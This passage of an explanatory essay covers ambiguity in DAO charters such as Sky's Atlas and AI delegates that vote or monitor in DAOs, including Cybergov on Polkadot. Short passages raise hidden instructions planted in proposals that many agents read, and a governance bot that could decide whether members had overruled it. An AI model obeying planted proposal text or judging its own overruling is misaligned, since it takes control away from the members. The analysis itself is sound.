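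The packages tend to pass easily. The August 24 package, which revised the accounting rules for Sky's business units among other things, received about 7.06 billion SKY (Sky, 2026), almost 15 times the minimum. The weekly edits continued in November, when Sky (2026) listed packages for the 2nd and the 9th.

Part of the Atlas is meant to become permanent. MakerDAO described the original as unfinished but already active, and said its text would become immutable once the organization reached a final "Endgame State". The current Atlas keeps this plan for the documents that state its principles and leaves the operational documents open to change.

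For now, anyone who applies the Atlas needs the latest copy. The May 11 package gave business units until September 1 to adopt the shutdown process. On August 17, another package proposed removing what appears to be that deadline. An AI delegate working from a copy saved in June would miss the change.

Article numbers can also differ between copies of the Atlas, so two people could accurately cite the same number but mean different rules. In March 2025, Atlas Axis, the firm that then maintained the text, proposed a new article on how Sky relates to its business units. Its *Agent Launch Atlas Edit Proposal* lists the article as A.1.13 in the Atlas's web portal and A.1.14 in the GitHub copy, where A.1.13 was an article about updating data.

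### Clear and borderline cases

A reader with the right copy may still not know how a rule applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained one reason in a 1958 article, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart placed the car in the core of the word's settled meaning and the others in a "penumbra", where the word alone does not give an answer. In those cases, a judge has to decide what the rule should cover, usually by considering its purpose.

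Better drafting can shrink the penumbra but not remove it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that people who write rules cannot foresee every case, so they have not settled all their aims. The park's managers wanted peace and quiet, and they were thinking of cars and buses. When a child turns up with an electric toy car, the managers have to decide for the first time whether quiet matters more than the child's fun.

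Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, doubted that words settle even the core cases. In a 1958 reply to Hart's article, Fuller imagined a group that wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it would not disturb anyone. Fuller concluded that people rely on a rule's purpose even when its words seem plain. The Atlas's definition of a spirit reading sits between the two views. Under it, readers must look for the purpose, as Fuller did, but they would need approval for an exception before moving the truck into the park.

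### Four kinds of ambiguity

Hart's bicycle example involves a vague word, one that clearly applies to some cases but may or may not apply to others. A charter can also contain conflicting clauses, fail to address a question that people need to settle, or leave it unclear who has the authority to decide. The Atlas and its amendments provide an example of each.

On July 27, 2026, Sky proposed a rule that nobody may change or end an Ecosystem Accord, an agreement between parties in Sky's system, without the consent of every affected party. One of the rule's exceptions lets Sky's voters act alone in a case of "misalignment with the Sky Ecosystem". A partner that steals funds would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a partner that promotes a rival stablecoin as well as Sky's would. The people who want to end the agreement would also decide what counts as misalignment, so a broad reading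 could leave the partner with little protection. Published examples or precedents would leave less room for dispute.

Sections 1 and 2.2 of the original Atlas directly contradicted each other. Section 1 gave the Scopes precedence over the Atlas because they were generally more up to date. Section 2.2 provided that the Atlas "supersedes and overrides all other competing rules or decisions". A lawyer would probably follow section 1 because it is narrower and was written for the period before Atlas v2. But a person or AI agent given only one of the sections would not have seen the conflict and could have confidently reached the wrong answer.

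Such a conflict needs a rule of priority. Sky adopted one for its business units, which it calls "Agents" although they are not AI agents. Each has its own token and a rulebook called an Artifact. Atlas Axis proposed making Artifacts "fully subordinate" to the Atlas, and the current Atlas contains that rule. The package that Sky (2025) put to a vote also included a protocol for resolving conflicts between an Artifact and the Atlas.

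Silence in the charter caused a practical problem at MakerDAO. The Atlas and the Scopes promised some payments in a new governance token that did not exist yet, without specifying what to pay in the meantime. The Facilitators decided that recipients would get MKR at the conversion rate in the Atlas, which preserved the value of what the DAO had promised. This is the only interpretation that MakerDAO lists in MIP113. A stricter reader could have concluded that no payment was due until the new token launched. Silence supports neither answer unless the charter has a default rule that whatever it does not mention is allowed, or forbidden.

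Authority was unclear in 2026 because parts of the Atlas still referred to several Core Facilitators when there was only one. Sky's June 8 package corrected rules on checking spells and handling misaligned edits, and removed an instruction that made sense only with more than one Core Facilitator. The poll page still listed "the Core Facilitators" as having submitted the package. Such errors matter because if a rule requires a second Facilitator to confirm a decision and there isn't one, a literal reader would conclude that nobody can make the decision.

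A week later, Sky proposed giving the Core Facilitator the final word on what goes into a spell when the people preparing it cannot agree. If there is "credible suspicion" that the Core Facilitator is compromised, the decision would pass to Core GovOps, the team that carries out the Core Council's technical work. This would settle who decides in ordinary cases, but in an emergency people could still disagree about whether the suspicion was credible.

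Before the June 22 package, the Core Facilitator alone could supersede, or set aside, a provision of the Atlas. In the package, Sky proposed moving this larger power to the Core Council. The Core Facilitator would announce each use of it on the public forum, and both Core GovOps and the council's risk adviser would have to confirm it. The Core Facilitator would keep the power to interpret the text flexibly, which can be hard to distinguish from the power to set it aside. If a Facilitator reads a requirement so loosely that it no longer requires anything, the effect is the same as setting it aside, but no one else has to confirm the reading.

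### Work that benefits the network

These problems can appear in a single spending decision. Suppose a DAO that runs a small payments network has a charter under which "treasury funds may be spent only on work that benefits the network". Three members each request $80,000. One wants to hire a firm to audit the network's software for security flaws, another wants to sponsor a conference, and the third wants the DAO to buy its own tokens on an exchange and destroy them.

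Each proposal has to pass two tests, since the money must pay for work and the work must benefit the network.

| Proposal | Does the money pay for work? | Does it benefit the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software audit | Yes | Yes, by finding flaws in software that the network uses | Clearly allowed |
| Conference sponsorship | In part | Depends on what the DAO gets in return | Borderline |
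| Token buyback | Not in the ordinary sense | Only indirectly, unless "network" includes token holders | Probably forbidden |

The audit falls within the core of the clause, as the car does in Hart's example. It would benefit the network even if the auditors found nothing, because users would have better reason to trust the software. A member could still oppose the audit as overpriced, but that objection concerns its merits, not the charter.

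The sponsorship is in the penumbra, so whether it qualifies depends on the details. If the $80,000 pays for a two-day workshop where programmers learn to build on the network, the case for it is strong. If it pays for a logo on a banner, the organizers have done some work, but the benefit to the network is speculative. Careful readers with the same facts could still disagree, because the clause does not specify how direct or likely a benefit must be.

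Supporters of the buyback can reasonably argue that it benefits the network, but that doesn't make the purchase of tokens a form of work. If buying an asset counted as work, the word would exclude almost nothing. The argument for a benefit is that destroying tokens may raise the price of the rest, which would make the network safer by making it more expensive for an attacker to buy a majority. Supporters could add that token holders are part of the network.

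A proposer could try to get around this by paying a trading firm $1,000 to carry out the buyback and giving it the other $79,000 to spend on tokens. A reader who followed only the letter of the clause might approve, because the firm would be doing work. But nearly all the money would still go to buying tokens, so a reader who considered the clause's spirit would vote against. That vote is also consistent with the letter, since the clause covers all the funds spent, not just the fee.

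The clause also does not specify whether lending treasury money counts as spending it, or who decides whether a benefit is real. If another article required the DAO to support its token's price, the two provisions would conflict over the buyback.

The payments DAO could reduce the ambiguity by adding examples to the clause, such as a software audit as an allowed expense and a token buyback as a forbidden one. The ENS constitution follows its articles with examples of what ENS may and may not do, and the current Atlas allows supporting documents that apply a rule to hypothetical facts. For sponsorships, the DAO would first have to decide what it wants from them. It could then require, for instance, that the money pay for teaching or technical work that the organizers describe in advance.

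## Whose instructions an AI delegate follows

The conference sponsorship at the payments DAO is a borderline case, so an AI delegate's vote on it depends heavily on the delegate's mandate, the instructions and limits under which it holds voting power. Suppose the organizers itemize their $80,000 request as $30,000 for a two-day programming workshop and $50,000 for a banner and a reception. A mandate can require the delegate to follow one member's preferences, apply the charter, or pursue a policy goal.

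| Mandate | Instruction | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's preferences | Vote as this member would | For | The member wants more publicity for the network and has backed every past event |
| The charter | Oppose whatever the charter forbids, otherwise abstain | Against | Most of the money buys publicity, and its benefit to the network is speculative |
| A policy goal | Support projects that produce free software | Abstain | The conference produces no software, so the goal gives no reason to vote either way |

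If the organizers put all $80,000 into the workshop, the charter delegate would drop its objection and abstain. The policy delegate would vote in favor only if the workshop also produced free software. The personal delegate might switch to voting against, because its member wanted publicity.

The charter mandate needs the words "otherwise abstain" because a charter permits many bad proposals. An operator who also wants the delegate to vote on permitted proposals has to add preferences or a goal, and should specify which instructions prevail if they conflict.

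### Personal models: Buterin and NEAR

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal delegates for DAOs in a post on X in February 2026. According to *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026), each member would have a language model, trained on the member's past messages and stated values, that would vote on routine matters and refer only key issues to the member. Buterin reasons that DAOs face thousands of decisions in many fields, and most people lack the time or skill to become expert in even one field. Members who cannot keep up now tend to delegate to large token holders, which concentrates power. *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity* reports that he also warned against handing power directly to AI systems.

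A model trained on someone's messages could reveal a lot about them, so the proposal includes protections for both the data and the voter. The model would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect, or through multi-party computation, which splits a calculation among several computers so that none of them has all the data. A zero-knowledge proof would show that someone is eligible to vote without revealing their wallet or their choice.

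Secret votes make bribery harder, because a buyer cannot check whether the seller voted as agreed. They also prevent small holders from copying large ones. But holders could still sell control of their vote, as people do on LobbyFi.

Buterin would filter out spam with prediction markets, in which agents bet on whether a DAO will accept a proposal and earn money if they are right. These markets measure a proposal's chance of passing, which can differ from its merits or its compliance with the charter. At the mapping DAO, agents could still profit by betting that the forbidden bond purchase will be accepted.

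The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has had similar plans. In *H-AI-L to the Chief*, Rettig (2025) announced work on an "AI President" that would govern NEAR so that people could focus on other things. In a draft of the *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, Laing set out a more gradual approach for House of Stake, NEAR's governance body. Developers would first build archetypes, AI personas that each represent a cluster of members with similar views. A member could then turn an archetype into a "digital twin" by giving it private memories and further training. Members could let their twins act more freely on some issues than on others, and would rate each vote afterwards so that the twin could improve. Laing forecast the twins for the first quarter of 2026.

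Personalized delegates do not seem to have arrived. Many readers told Laing that the draft tried to do too much, so the final version, NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, had only three products. The one for early 2026 was a single delegate that would vote according to automated evaluations of each proposal and might be personalized later. The evaluations would check whether a proposal was clear and complete, and whether it fit NEAR's mission and priorities. This delegate would therefore have applied the same standards for everyone who used it, which is closer to a charter mandate than to a personal one.

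Laing and Waugh released a test version of the first product, an advisory website, in late 2025 (*AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)*). They planned to add a preview of the AI delegate by the end of the year, but soon decided to polish existing features instead. House of Stake's published plan for April to December 2026 does not mention AI delegates, and its budget outline mentions language models only as a way for developers to work with governance data. Rettig has left the foundation (*Farewell and Thanks*, posted under the name Lane). A research project on AI delegates with Stanford OpenLab was due to begin in January 2026, but the forum thread where House of Stake announced it contains no results.

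### Schneider's constitutional agents

Nathan Schneider arrived at a version of the charter mandate in *Constitutional agents for online governance* while working on a different problem. In most online communities, whoever runs the server or administers the group makes the decisions, and members have little recourse. Schneider calls the widespread acceptance of this arrangement "implicit feudalism".

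Schneider first wanted to replace it with "modular politics", in which fixed software at the base of a community would hold the administrator's powers. Members could add modules to the software, such as a referendum to remove an administrator or a randomly chosen panel to approve policies. The base had to be deterministic, always producing the same result from the same inputs, so that members could rely on it to follow its rules rather than anyone's wishes. A deterministic base would also keep people with technical skills from gradually gaining power. Schneider belongs to Social.coop, a social media cooperative whose technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions but sometimes does so slowly or not at all.

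DAOs come close to this design, and Schneider sees their troubles as a reason to doubt it. People have hacked DAOs and exploited their rules, and representatives have not always served the people they represent. Clear rules invite people to violate their spirit for private gain. If the rules become complicated, only technical experts understand them, and those experts regain the power the design was meant to take from them.

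Two developments changed Schneider's mind. Anthropic published a constitution of nearly 30,000 words that guides its Claude models mainly through readable prose rather than a long list of commands. Around the same time, people began letting an agent program called OpenClaw manage their computers from plain-language instructions. Schneider concluded that each community could have a governance bot whose programming is the community's own constitution. This constitution could require a majority vote for some decisions and describe the community's values for the bot to consider in others. Members could write and change it without a programmer.

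Neither development shows that a bot would apply a community's constitution faithfully. Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude, but most communities could only give theirs as input to a model that is already trained. Schneider also acknowledges that OpenClaw's users have seen "all kinds of mayhem".

Schneider describes the conclusion as reluctant and still has several doubts. The bot would give varying answers to the same input. The leading models have biases from their training and design, which Schneider hopes a well-written constitution could offset. Research at Metagov, a group Schneider works with, suggests that bringing AI into governance mostly replaces the work of running a community with the work of managing bots.

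Schneider's bot would also have more power than an AI delegate, because it would carry out decisions as well as help make them. Schneider suggests that a supermajority of members could overrule it. That safeguard works only if ordinary software counts the vote and enforces the result, since otherwise the bot would decide whether the members had overruled it. An AI delegate does not create this problem, because smart contracts or trusted people count the votes.

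### Blockful's declared biases

Blockful, the security firm that bought votes in the Arbitrum Security Council election, had earlier built AI delegates. It gave each one a published policy bias, rather than trying to make it neutral, so that token holders could choose the one they agreed with. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes a delegate at ENS that favors public goods, meaning projects that anyone can use. The model received its bias instructions, the ENS constitution and a proposal, then voted yes or no and gave a reason.

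Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* announced five such delegates in 2024. The firm would write the biases of two, one for public goods and one for the DAO's longevity, and choose the other three through a public contest. It would also ask the DAO to delegate a million tokens to each. Together the five would have held about 1.6 percent of the votes delegated in March 2025. However, a million tokens is the minimum for submitting a binding proposal at Arbitrum, so each delegate could have qualified to make proposals as well as vote.

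The first published instruction for the ENS delegate is to have "a strong preference toward funding public goods projects". Blockful describes the delegate more strictly, as supporting only proposals that advance that goal. If ENS had to renew a contract for server maintenance, a delegate following the instructions could vote for the renewal, but one that fit Blockful's description would have to vote against it. A token holder who had read only the description would therefore be wrong about the vote if the model followed the instructions and supported the renewal.

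The bias can also conflict with Article III of the constitution, which puts the naming system ahead of other public goods. The delegate received both texts, but the published instructions do not specify which one takes priority. If a good public project asks for money that ENS may need itself, the model has to decide which text to follow.

### The case for AI delegates

The three mandates share a general argument for AI delegates, which has four premises and a conclusion:

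1. Members lack the time to study every proposal.
2. An AI agent can read everything.
3. Members can instruct it in plain language.
4. Members can inspect those instructions.
5. An AI delegate therefore represents members better than a human delegate or an unused vote does.

Each premise is partly true, but each also leaves out something that the conclusion needs.

### Lack of time and lack of incentive

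Many members lack time, but small holders also have little reason to spend it on voting, because their votes rarely change a result. At House of Stake, where people get votes by locking tokens, they locked more when there were proposals to vote on. As of March 23, 2026, only 139 of the 425 addresses with locked tokens had delegated to someone else. House of Stake took this as a sign that holders want direct influence. But people who lock tokens are the most engaged holders, so these figures are little evidence of what the many who never lock theirs want.

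If incentives are the problem, a DAO could pay people instead of using AI. Blockful itself later proposed this at ENS in *Delegation Incentives Program*, posted under the name gov.blockful.eth. The proposal was for a 90-day trial that would pay both active delegates and the holders who delegate to them. *Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, by avsa.eth, reports that ENS approved 90,000 of its tokens and 5 ether for the program, with a start date of July 1, 2026.

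Paying people to vote does not guarantee that they will study the proposals or vote honestly. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Manvir Schneider, 2026) models representatives who care only about their pay and the effort of becoming informed. If representatives share a reward in proportion to their voting weight, they earn the same whichever way they vote, so they have no financial reason to vote for the option they believe is right. Paying only the winning side, and only if that side is large enough, can give them a reason to do so when they all put in equal effort. But the same rule can also sustain outcomes in which they vote insincerely.

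An AI agent does not need a reward to finish a long document, but its operator has costs and can save money by using a cheaper model or giving it less material. Members also need a reason to choose a good agent and check its work, but each still has only a tiny effect on the outcome.

### An agent that reads so that members need not

A model can process a 60-page proposal in minutes, but it needs the right context to judge the proposal. A tester asked a chatbot on NEAR's governance website how to create a proposal at House of Stake and got generic advice about writing proposals. The developers then gave the chatbot tools to search proposals and House of Stake documents. Missing context is probably the easiest problem to fix in relying on a model to judge proposals.

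Agents can also write proposals, which could leave a DAO with far more to read. O'Reilly describes this problem at Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, where AI agents made code changes easy to generate while a few core developers still had to review them by hand. DAOs could also use agents to review proposals. But if the agents refer one proposal in 50 to people, and the number of proposals rises from 100 to 5,000 a year, people would have to consider 100 a year instead of two.

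A more fundamental objection is that members learn what they want partly by reading and arguing. A member who favors the conference sponsorship may change sides after a programmer explains in the forum that earlier conferences attracted no developers. A personal model trained on the member's old messages would still vote in favor. *Conversation Networks* (2025) uses the term "civic muscle" for the skills and habits people need to govern themselves, and argues that people should own the decisions AI helps them make. If agents handle everything routine, members may lack those skills when an important decision comes up.

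Defenders can reply that most token holders do not deliberate now, so an agent would take little away from them. In Buterin's model, the agent would also refer key issues to its owner, which might bring people into debates they would otherwise miss. This is a good answer for holders who never vote, but a weaker one for active voters, who might stop reading once they had an agent. Both groups would depend on the agent to recognize which issues were important.

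### What plain instructions leave to the model

People without technical training can write a mandate in plain language, but short instructions leave many questions open. "Support public goods" does not specify whether a good project is worth an extra $100,000, or how to weigh benefits today against a larger reserve next year. The model settles such questions using tendencies it acquired in training, which its developer influenced and the members did not choose.

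Human delegates also have biases, but these differ from one delegate to another, while thousands of AI agents may run on the same model and share its biases. Suppose 1,000 members with equal holdings are evenly divided on a spending proposal, and 80 percent of their agents vote as the members would have. If the 200 errors are split equally between the two sides, they cancel out and the vote is still 500 to 500. If the model is biased toward spending and all 200 errors turn a "no" into a "yes", the proposal passes by 700 to 300.

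Experiments suggest that models can learn individual preferences to some extent. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained six language models on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of proposals drawn from 67 policies of the two main candidates, and the models learned from some of these choices to predict others. They tended to do better than a rule that assumed people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side of politics. Using the models to fill in missing answers from a sample of participants also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted.

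That comparison is fairly easy to win, because many people disagree with their own candidate about something. The models also learned from people's choices rather than from a written description of their values, so the experiment supports personal training more than plain-language instruction. It used models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better.

Some critics object to having an AI guess what members want. *Conversation Networks* argues that AI should refuse tasks that require subjective judgments about what other people feel or want, and should organize information instead. BeTrueCore, which is promoting its own voting system, also argues in *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* that people should express their values directly. But an unused vote doesn't express anyone's values either, and members can reduce the guessing by telling their agent to abstain when it is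 unsure, though these abstentions would leave some of the turnout problem in place.

### Inspecting the instructions and supervising the agent

Published instructions make an AI delegate more open than most human delegates, whose motives nobody can read. They are useful only if the operator uses them and the model follows them. Blockful ran its agents on its own servers, so token holders had to trust the firm to run the published text unchanged. The firm listed verifiable AI models among the improvements it still needed to make. A trusted execution environment can provide evidence of which program ran, but not of whether the model understood its instructions correctly.

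For personal delegates, privacy also conflicts with inspection. The owner of a model trained on private messages can check its instructions, but other members cannot, so they would not know if many agents had the same flaw. This lack of outside inspection is more acceptable when each agent casts only its owner's votes than when one agent casts votes for thousands of members.

Laing's draft included audits of agents' reasoning, ratings after every vote and a veto that only people could use, and some of this would take up members' time. Suppose a DAO votes on 200 proposals a year. A member who spends 20 minutes on each needs about 67 hours. Spending five minutes checking each of an agent's votes and the reasoning behind it would take about 17 hours, and checking a random tenth of them would take less than two. But if the agent made one disastrous mistake, a random check would have only a 10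 percent chance of including it, so checking every large payment would be a better use of the two hours.

Supervisors may also get worse at the job. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research suggesting that people in highly automated work gradually lose some of their ability to detect errors, especially when the drawbacks of questioning the system outweigh the benefits they expect. Token holders fit that description well, since many did not monitor their human delegates either.

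### Better than a human delegate or an unused vote

Let *q* be the share of proposals on which an AI delegate would vote the way a member would after studying the proposal carefully. Each of the member's tokens then supports the member's side with probability *q* and the opposite side with probability 1 − *q*, for an average net gain of 2*q* − 1. An unused vote has a net gain of zero, so using an AI delegate is better than not voting if *q* is above one half.

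A human delegate is harder to beat. If the delegate votes on a share *t* of proposals and agrees with the member on a share *h* of those, the net gain is *t*(2*h* − 1). For example, a delegate who agrees 90 percent of the time but votes on only 40 percent of proposals has a net gain of 0.32, and an AI delegate that always votes does better if *q* is above 66 percent. If the same human delegate voted on every proposal, the AI delegate would have to agree with the member more than 90 percent of the time to do better.

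The calculation supports replacing absent delegates with AI ones, but it weights every proposal equally. An agent that is right about 199 small grants and wrong about a transfer of the whole treasury would score 99.5 percent, even though its one mistake would ruin the DAO. The calculation also leaves out what human delegates do besides voting, such as persuading others or raising an alarm, as the prominent member at Indexed Finance did.

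A commenter on NEAR's roadmap suggested limiting the voting power that members can delegate to an AI agent while the technology is new. Laing expected it to take years for AI delegates to hold most of the votes at NEAR, "if ever". A limit on each agent would contain the damage from one faulty mandate. It would protect much less against a flaw in a model that many agents share, or against hidden instructions in a proposal that they all read. A DAO would therefore also need to limit how many votes depend on the same model.

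## AI agents that advise, monitor and vote in DAOs

A mandate matters less when an agent only advises, because people still cast the votes. Delegates at Scroll, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, seem to prefer that arrangement. In a survey that Scroll (2025) published, 83 percent of respondents wanted AI summaries of proposals, the same share wanted summaries of forum discussions, and 67 percent wanted reminders of voting deadlines. Nobody chose "I don't want to use AI tools". But when asked what AI should not do, delegates objected to agents that vote without human oversight.

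Scroll does not give the number of respondents, but every percentage fits a group of 12, in which case 83 percent would be ten people. Delegates who answered a survey about AI tools may also like the tools more than delegates who did not.

More than half of the delegates wanted an assistant to suggest the written reasons they post with their votes, but some objected to automating the writing completely, because the delegate's own voice and reasoning could disappear. This could happen even with an assistant, since a delegate who is short of time may post its suggestion unchanged.

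### Summaries

A summary is useful only if it keeps the facts that decide the vote. At the payments DAO, "$80,000 to sponsor a developer conference" would summarize the conference proposal accurately but omit the split between the workshop and the publicity, which was the charter delegate's reason for voting against it. Scroll's delegates listed oversimplified summaries among their concerns. A tool could reduce the problem by always listing the payments, recipients and conditions, each linked to its source passage.

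Such summaries are already available on Polkadot, a blockchain whose token holders vote on payments from a shared treasury. Subsquare, a website where they read and discuss proposals, offers an AI summary alongside the full text. *CLARYS.AI Beta Product Development*, a proposal listed on Subsquare, requested treasury money to develop an AI governance assistant. While voting was still open, 99.6 percent of the votes were against it. PolkaWorld, one of the voters, doubted that people would use the product and thought the treasury was not ready to fund general-purpose AI tools.

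Reviewing a proposal can also require research beyond its text. In the forum thread *AI-Driven Governance & Security for ICP*, about the Internet Computer blockchain, one participant found AI useful for building tools that fetch and organize records about the network's computers and their operators. The participant would not rely entirely on an AI-generated review, because most of the work is comparing those records with other sources, such as public registries. An agent that can search the web could do part of this work, but a summarizer given only the proposal could not.

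### Checking what a proposal's code does

A monitor that compares a proposal's code with its description must decode the transactions the contract would run, work out their effects, such as payments or new permissions, and match each effect with something in the description. Any effect missing from the description is a reason for alarm. At Tornado Cash, a monitor would have had to notice the hidden self-destruct routine and recognize that it let the attacker replace the code after the vote.

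AI tools have done well in tests of a related task, finding security flaws in smart contracts. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTScan, which uses a language model to match code against known types of flaws and then confirms the matches with conventional analysis. More than 90 percent of its alarms on token contracts were correct, and it found nine flaws that human auditors had missed. It took about 14 seconds per 1,000 lines of code and cost about a cent per scan. Another tool, iAudit, in which several specialized models debate the cause of a flaw, classified 91 percent of cases correctly. Both tools were built around older models, so versions using current models could probably do better.

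These scores do not carry over directly to DAO proposals. A malicious proposal may contain no flaw, because code that sends the treasury to an attacker can work as its author intended. Harmful proposals are also rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful proposals and flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If five of 1,000 proposals are harmful, the monitor will flag four or five of them along with about 100 harmless ones, so more than 95 percent of its alarms will be false. The DAO would need a second tool or a person to sort the alarms before they reached voters.

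After a vote, an agent could continue monitoring by comparing the transactions the contract executes with the proposal that passed, for instance to check that a grant went to the right address. As of September 2026, Shen and colleagues had found no project that reported doing this in production.

Shen and colleagues also show that many more projects mention governance than the 10 whose agents take part in it. Of the 750 classified projects with usable descriptions, 91 mentioned governance, voting, proposals or a DAO, and 44 of those mentioned an agent in a sentence about governance. Of the 44, 23 only offered voting rights to people who bought the project's token, and another 11 described rules that agents must follow. One of the remaining 10 is a large general-purpose blockchain. The other nine projects' tokens were worth a total of $50 million, out of $15.46 billion for all the classified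 projects.

### Cybergov, from proposal to vote

Cybergov is an AI delegate that has voted on Polkadot with real voting power. Its builder, Karim, proposed it as a "social experiment" in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, a 2025 application to a program in which the Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, lent voting power to delegates. The foundation accepted two AI agents, Cybergov and GoverNoun. Each received 200,000 DOT of voting power on Polkadot and 5,000 KSM on Kusama, a related network, according to yay.oi's *DecentralizedVoices*. Seven DAOs received 2 million DOT each and had to take part in at least half of the votes, a requirement that did not apply to the AI agents.

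Karim built the first version in 10 to 15 hours. The write-up of Cybergov describes how it gets from a proposal to a vote:

1. A program checks for new proposals every hour. Karim wanted it to wait a day or two before going further, so that proposers could finish their text, but the delay was not yet active at launch.
2. The program downloads the proposal from Subsquare and stores a copy.
3. A language model with neutral instructions answers simple questions about the text, producing a cleaned version for the voting models.
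4. A public server at GitHub, a website where programmers share and run code, runs the voting software. Three models, each with a different directive, read the cleaned version, and each returns a vote and a reason.
5. The software combines the three results into one vote.
6. It submits the vote to the blockchain along with a hash of the evidence.
7. It posts the reasons as a public comment, with links to the files.

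A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. Cybergov hashes the models' inputs and outputs and lists the results in a file called a manifest, which also identifies the version of the code. It then hashes the manifest and records that hash on the blockchain with the vote. The same hash appears in the output of the GitHub run, which Karim does not control. Anyone can therefore check the published files against the hash recorded with the vote. Someone still has to compare the cleaned version of the proposal with the original to judge whether it is fair.

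A trial comment under *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*, on a test copy of Subsquare, links to the final vote, the text the models received, each model's assessment, the manifest and the GitHub run. Because of early bugs, the software posted the same comment many times and gave reasons that concern a different proposal from the one discussed on the page.

Karim keeps the account that holds the delegated votes on an offline device. That account authorizes a separate proxy account to vote for it. A thief who obtained the proxy's key could cast votes but not take over the main account.

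### Evidence behind a link

Cybergov is designed to abstain if a proposal relies heavily on external links, because someone can edit a linked document after the vote, and then nobody can verify what the models judged. Many older links on Polkadot also no longer work or lead to documents the public cannot open. Karim estimated that fetching linked documents reliably would make the project ten times as complex.

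The rule makes votes easier to verify, but it can exclude the most important evidence. A forum commenter noted that linked documents often contain the budget, detailed milestones and earlier related proposals. An honest proposer with a careful budget in a Google Doc would therefore get an abstention. A proposer who expected Cybergov to vote against the plan would also get an abstention by moving its weakest parts behind a link. Saving and hashing a copy of each document before the vote would address both cases, but it would require the extra work that Karim wanted to avoid.

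### What Karim planned and what Karim built

The first version did less than the application had proposed.

| Part | Application | First version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three open-source models at zero or low temperature | Three models, with public runs |
| Information | Proposal, discussion, token price, treasury balance, facts about the proposer | Cleaned text of the proposal |
| Further research | Models could look up missing facts | None; searching past proposals left for a later version |
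| Storage of evidence | IPFS, a decentralized file network | Ordinary cloud storage, with a hash on the blockchain |

A model that doesn't have the treasury balance can judge whether a $100,000 request looks reasonable for the work, but not whether the DAO can afford it. Karim similarly describes the first version as evaluating whether a proposal looks good rather than whether its team will deliver.

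The application named the models after three computers in the anime series *Evangelion*. It assigned Balthazar to Polkadot's strategic growth and market position, Caspar to the treasury and the ecosystem's short- to medium-term health, and Melchior to security and long-term resilience. However, Melchior's published reasons focus on growth and return on investment, while Caspar's focus on ensuring that Polkadot "outlives us all". Caspar and Melchior seem to have swapped roles. This would not affect the result if the three votes count equally, but a token holder who relied on the application would be mistaken about each model's priorities.

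### A vote on a faulty proposal

Cybergov voted on Polkadot's referendum 1714, which is listed on Subsquare as *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard*. A preimage is the encoded action that the network carries out if a proposal passes. The proposer had submitted a faulty one and left a note directing voters to referendum 1715 instead.

All three models abstained. In the reasons Cybergov published, Balthazar found neither strategic value nor risk in the proposal. Melchior found nothing to evaluate, since the proposal requested no money and existed only "to be disregarded". Caspar abstained to avoid endorsing or rejecting "a non-issue".

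These reasons are coherent, but a vote against would probably have been better. The referendum was still open, and if it had passed, the network would have tried to carry out the faulty action. The models found no plan to assess, but the proposer still needed people to vote against the referendum. One person commented that they had done so "as requested by the proposer". The final tally was about 30.73 million DOT against and 10 DOT in favor, so Cybergov's 200,000 DOT could not have changed the outcome.

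### Re-votes and present status

Anyone who thinks Cybergov has made a mistake can request a re-vote on a public page. The software then repeats the procedure, and the person who starts it can specify only the network and the proposal's number. People can also suggest changes to the models' instructions.

Requests for re-votes can bias the results even if everyone acts openly, because people mostly ask when they dislike the first answer. Suppose the models oppose a borderline proposal in 80 percent of runs and support it in 20 percent. If supporters can keep asking until they get the answer they want, their chance of success rises from 20 percent with one run to 49 percent with three (1 − 0.8³). Allowing a re-vote only when someone identifies a specific error in the input or the procedure would prevent this.

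At launch, every comment linked to the latest vote on a proposal, so after a re-vote, the links under the original reasons would have led to the new files instead of the original evidence. Karim planned to write a script to fix this.

The foundation's delegation ran from September 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026, according to Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices*, and the program has no current round. Blockchain.News' *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices After Cohort 5* (2025) quotes the foundation as calling Cohort 5 "the last for now". Cybergov's code is public and can still run, but without the foundation's delegation it can vote only with tokens from other holders. Karim had said the project would be a success if at least one person or group besides the foundation delegated to it.

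### Three models as a jury

Karim's argument for using three models resembles one that the Marquis de Condorcet made about juries in 1785. If each model is right more than half the time, and the models judge independently, their majority should be right more often than any one of them. For three judges who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The first term covers the cases where all three are right, and the second covers those where exactly two are. If *p* = 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

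The calculation depends on both assumptions. If each model is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time, so the jury is less accurate than a single model. Karim assumed that the models would do better than a coin toss, which is plausible but hard to test without an agreed way to score their votes.

The assumption that the models judge independently is the weaker one. Suppose the three models share one judgment in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 74.2 percent of cases, which halves the improvement over a single model from 8.4 to 4.2 percentage points.

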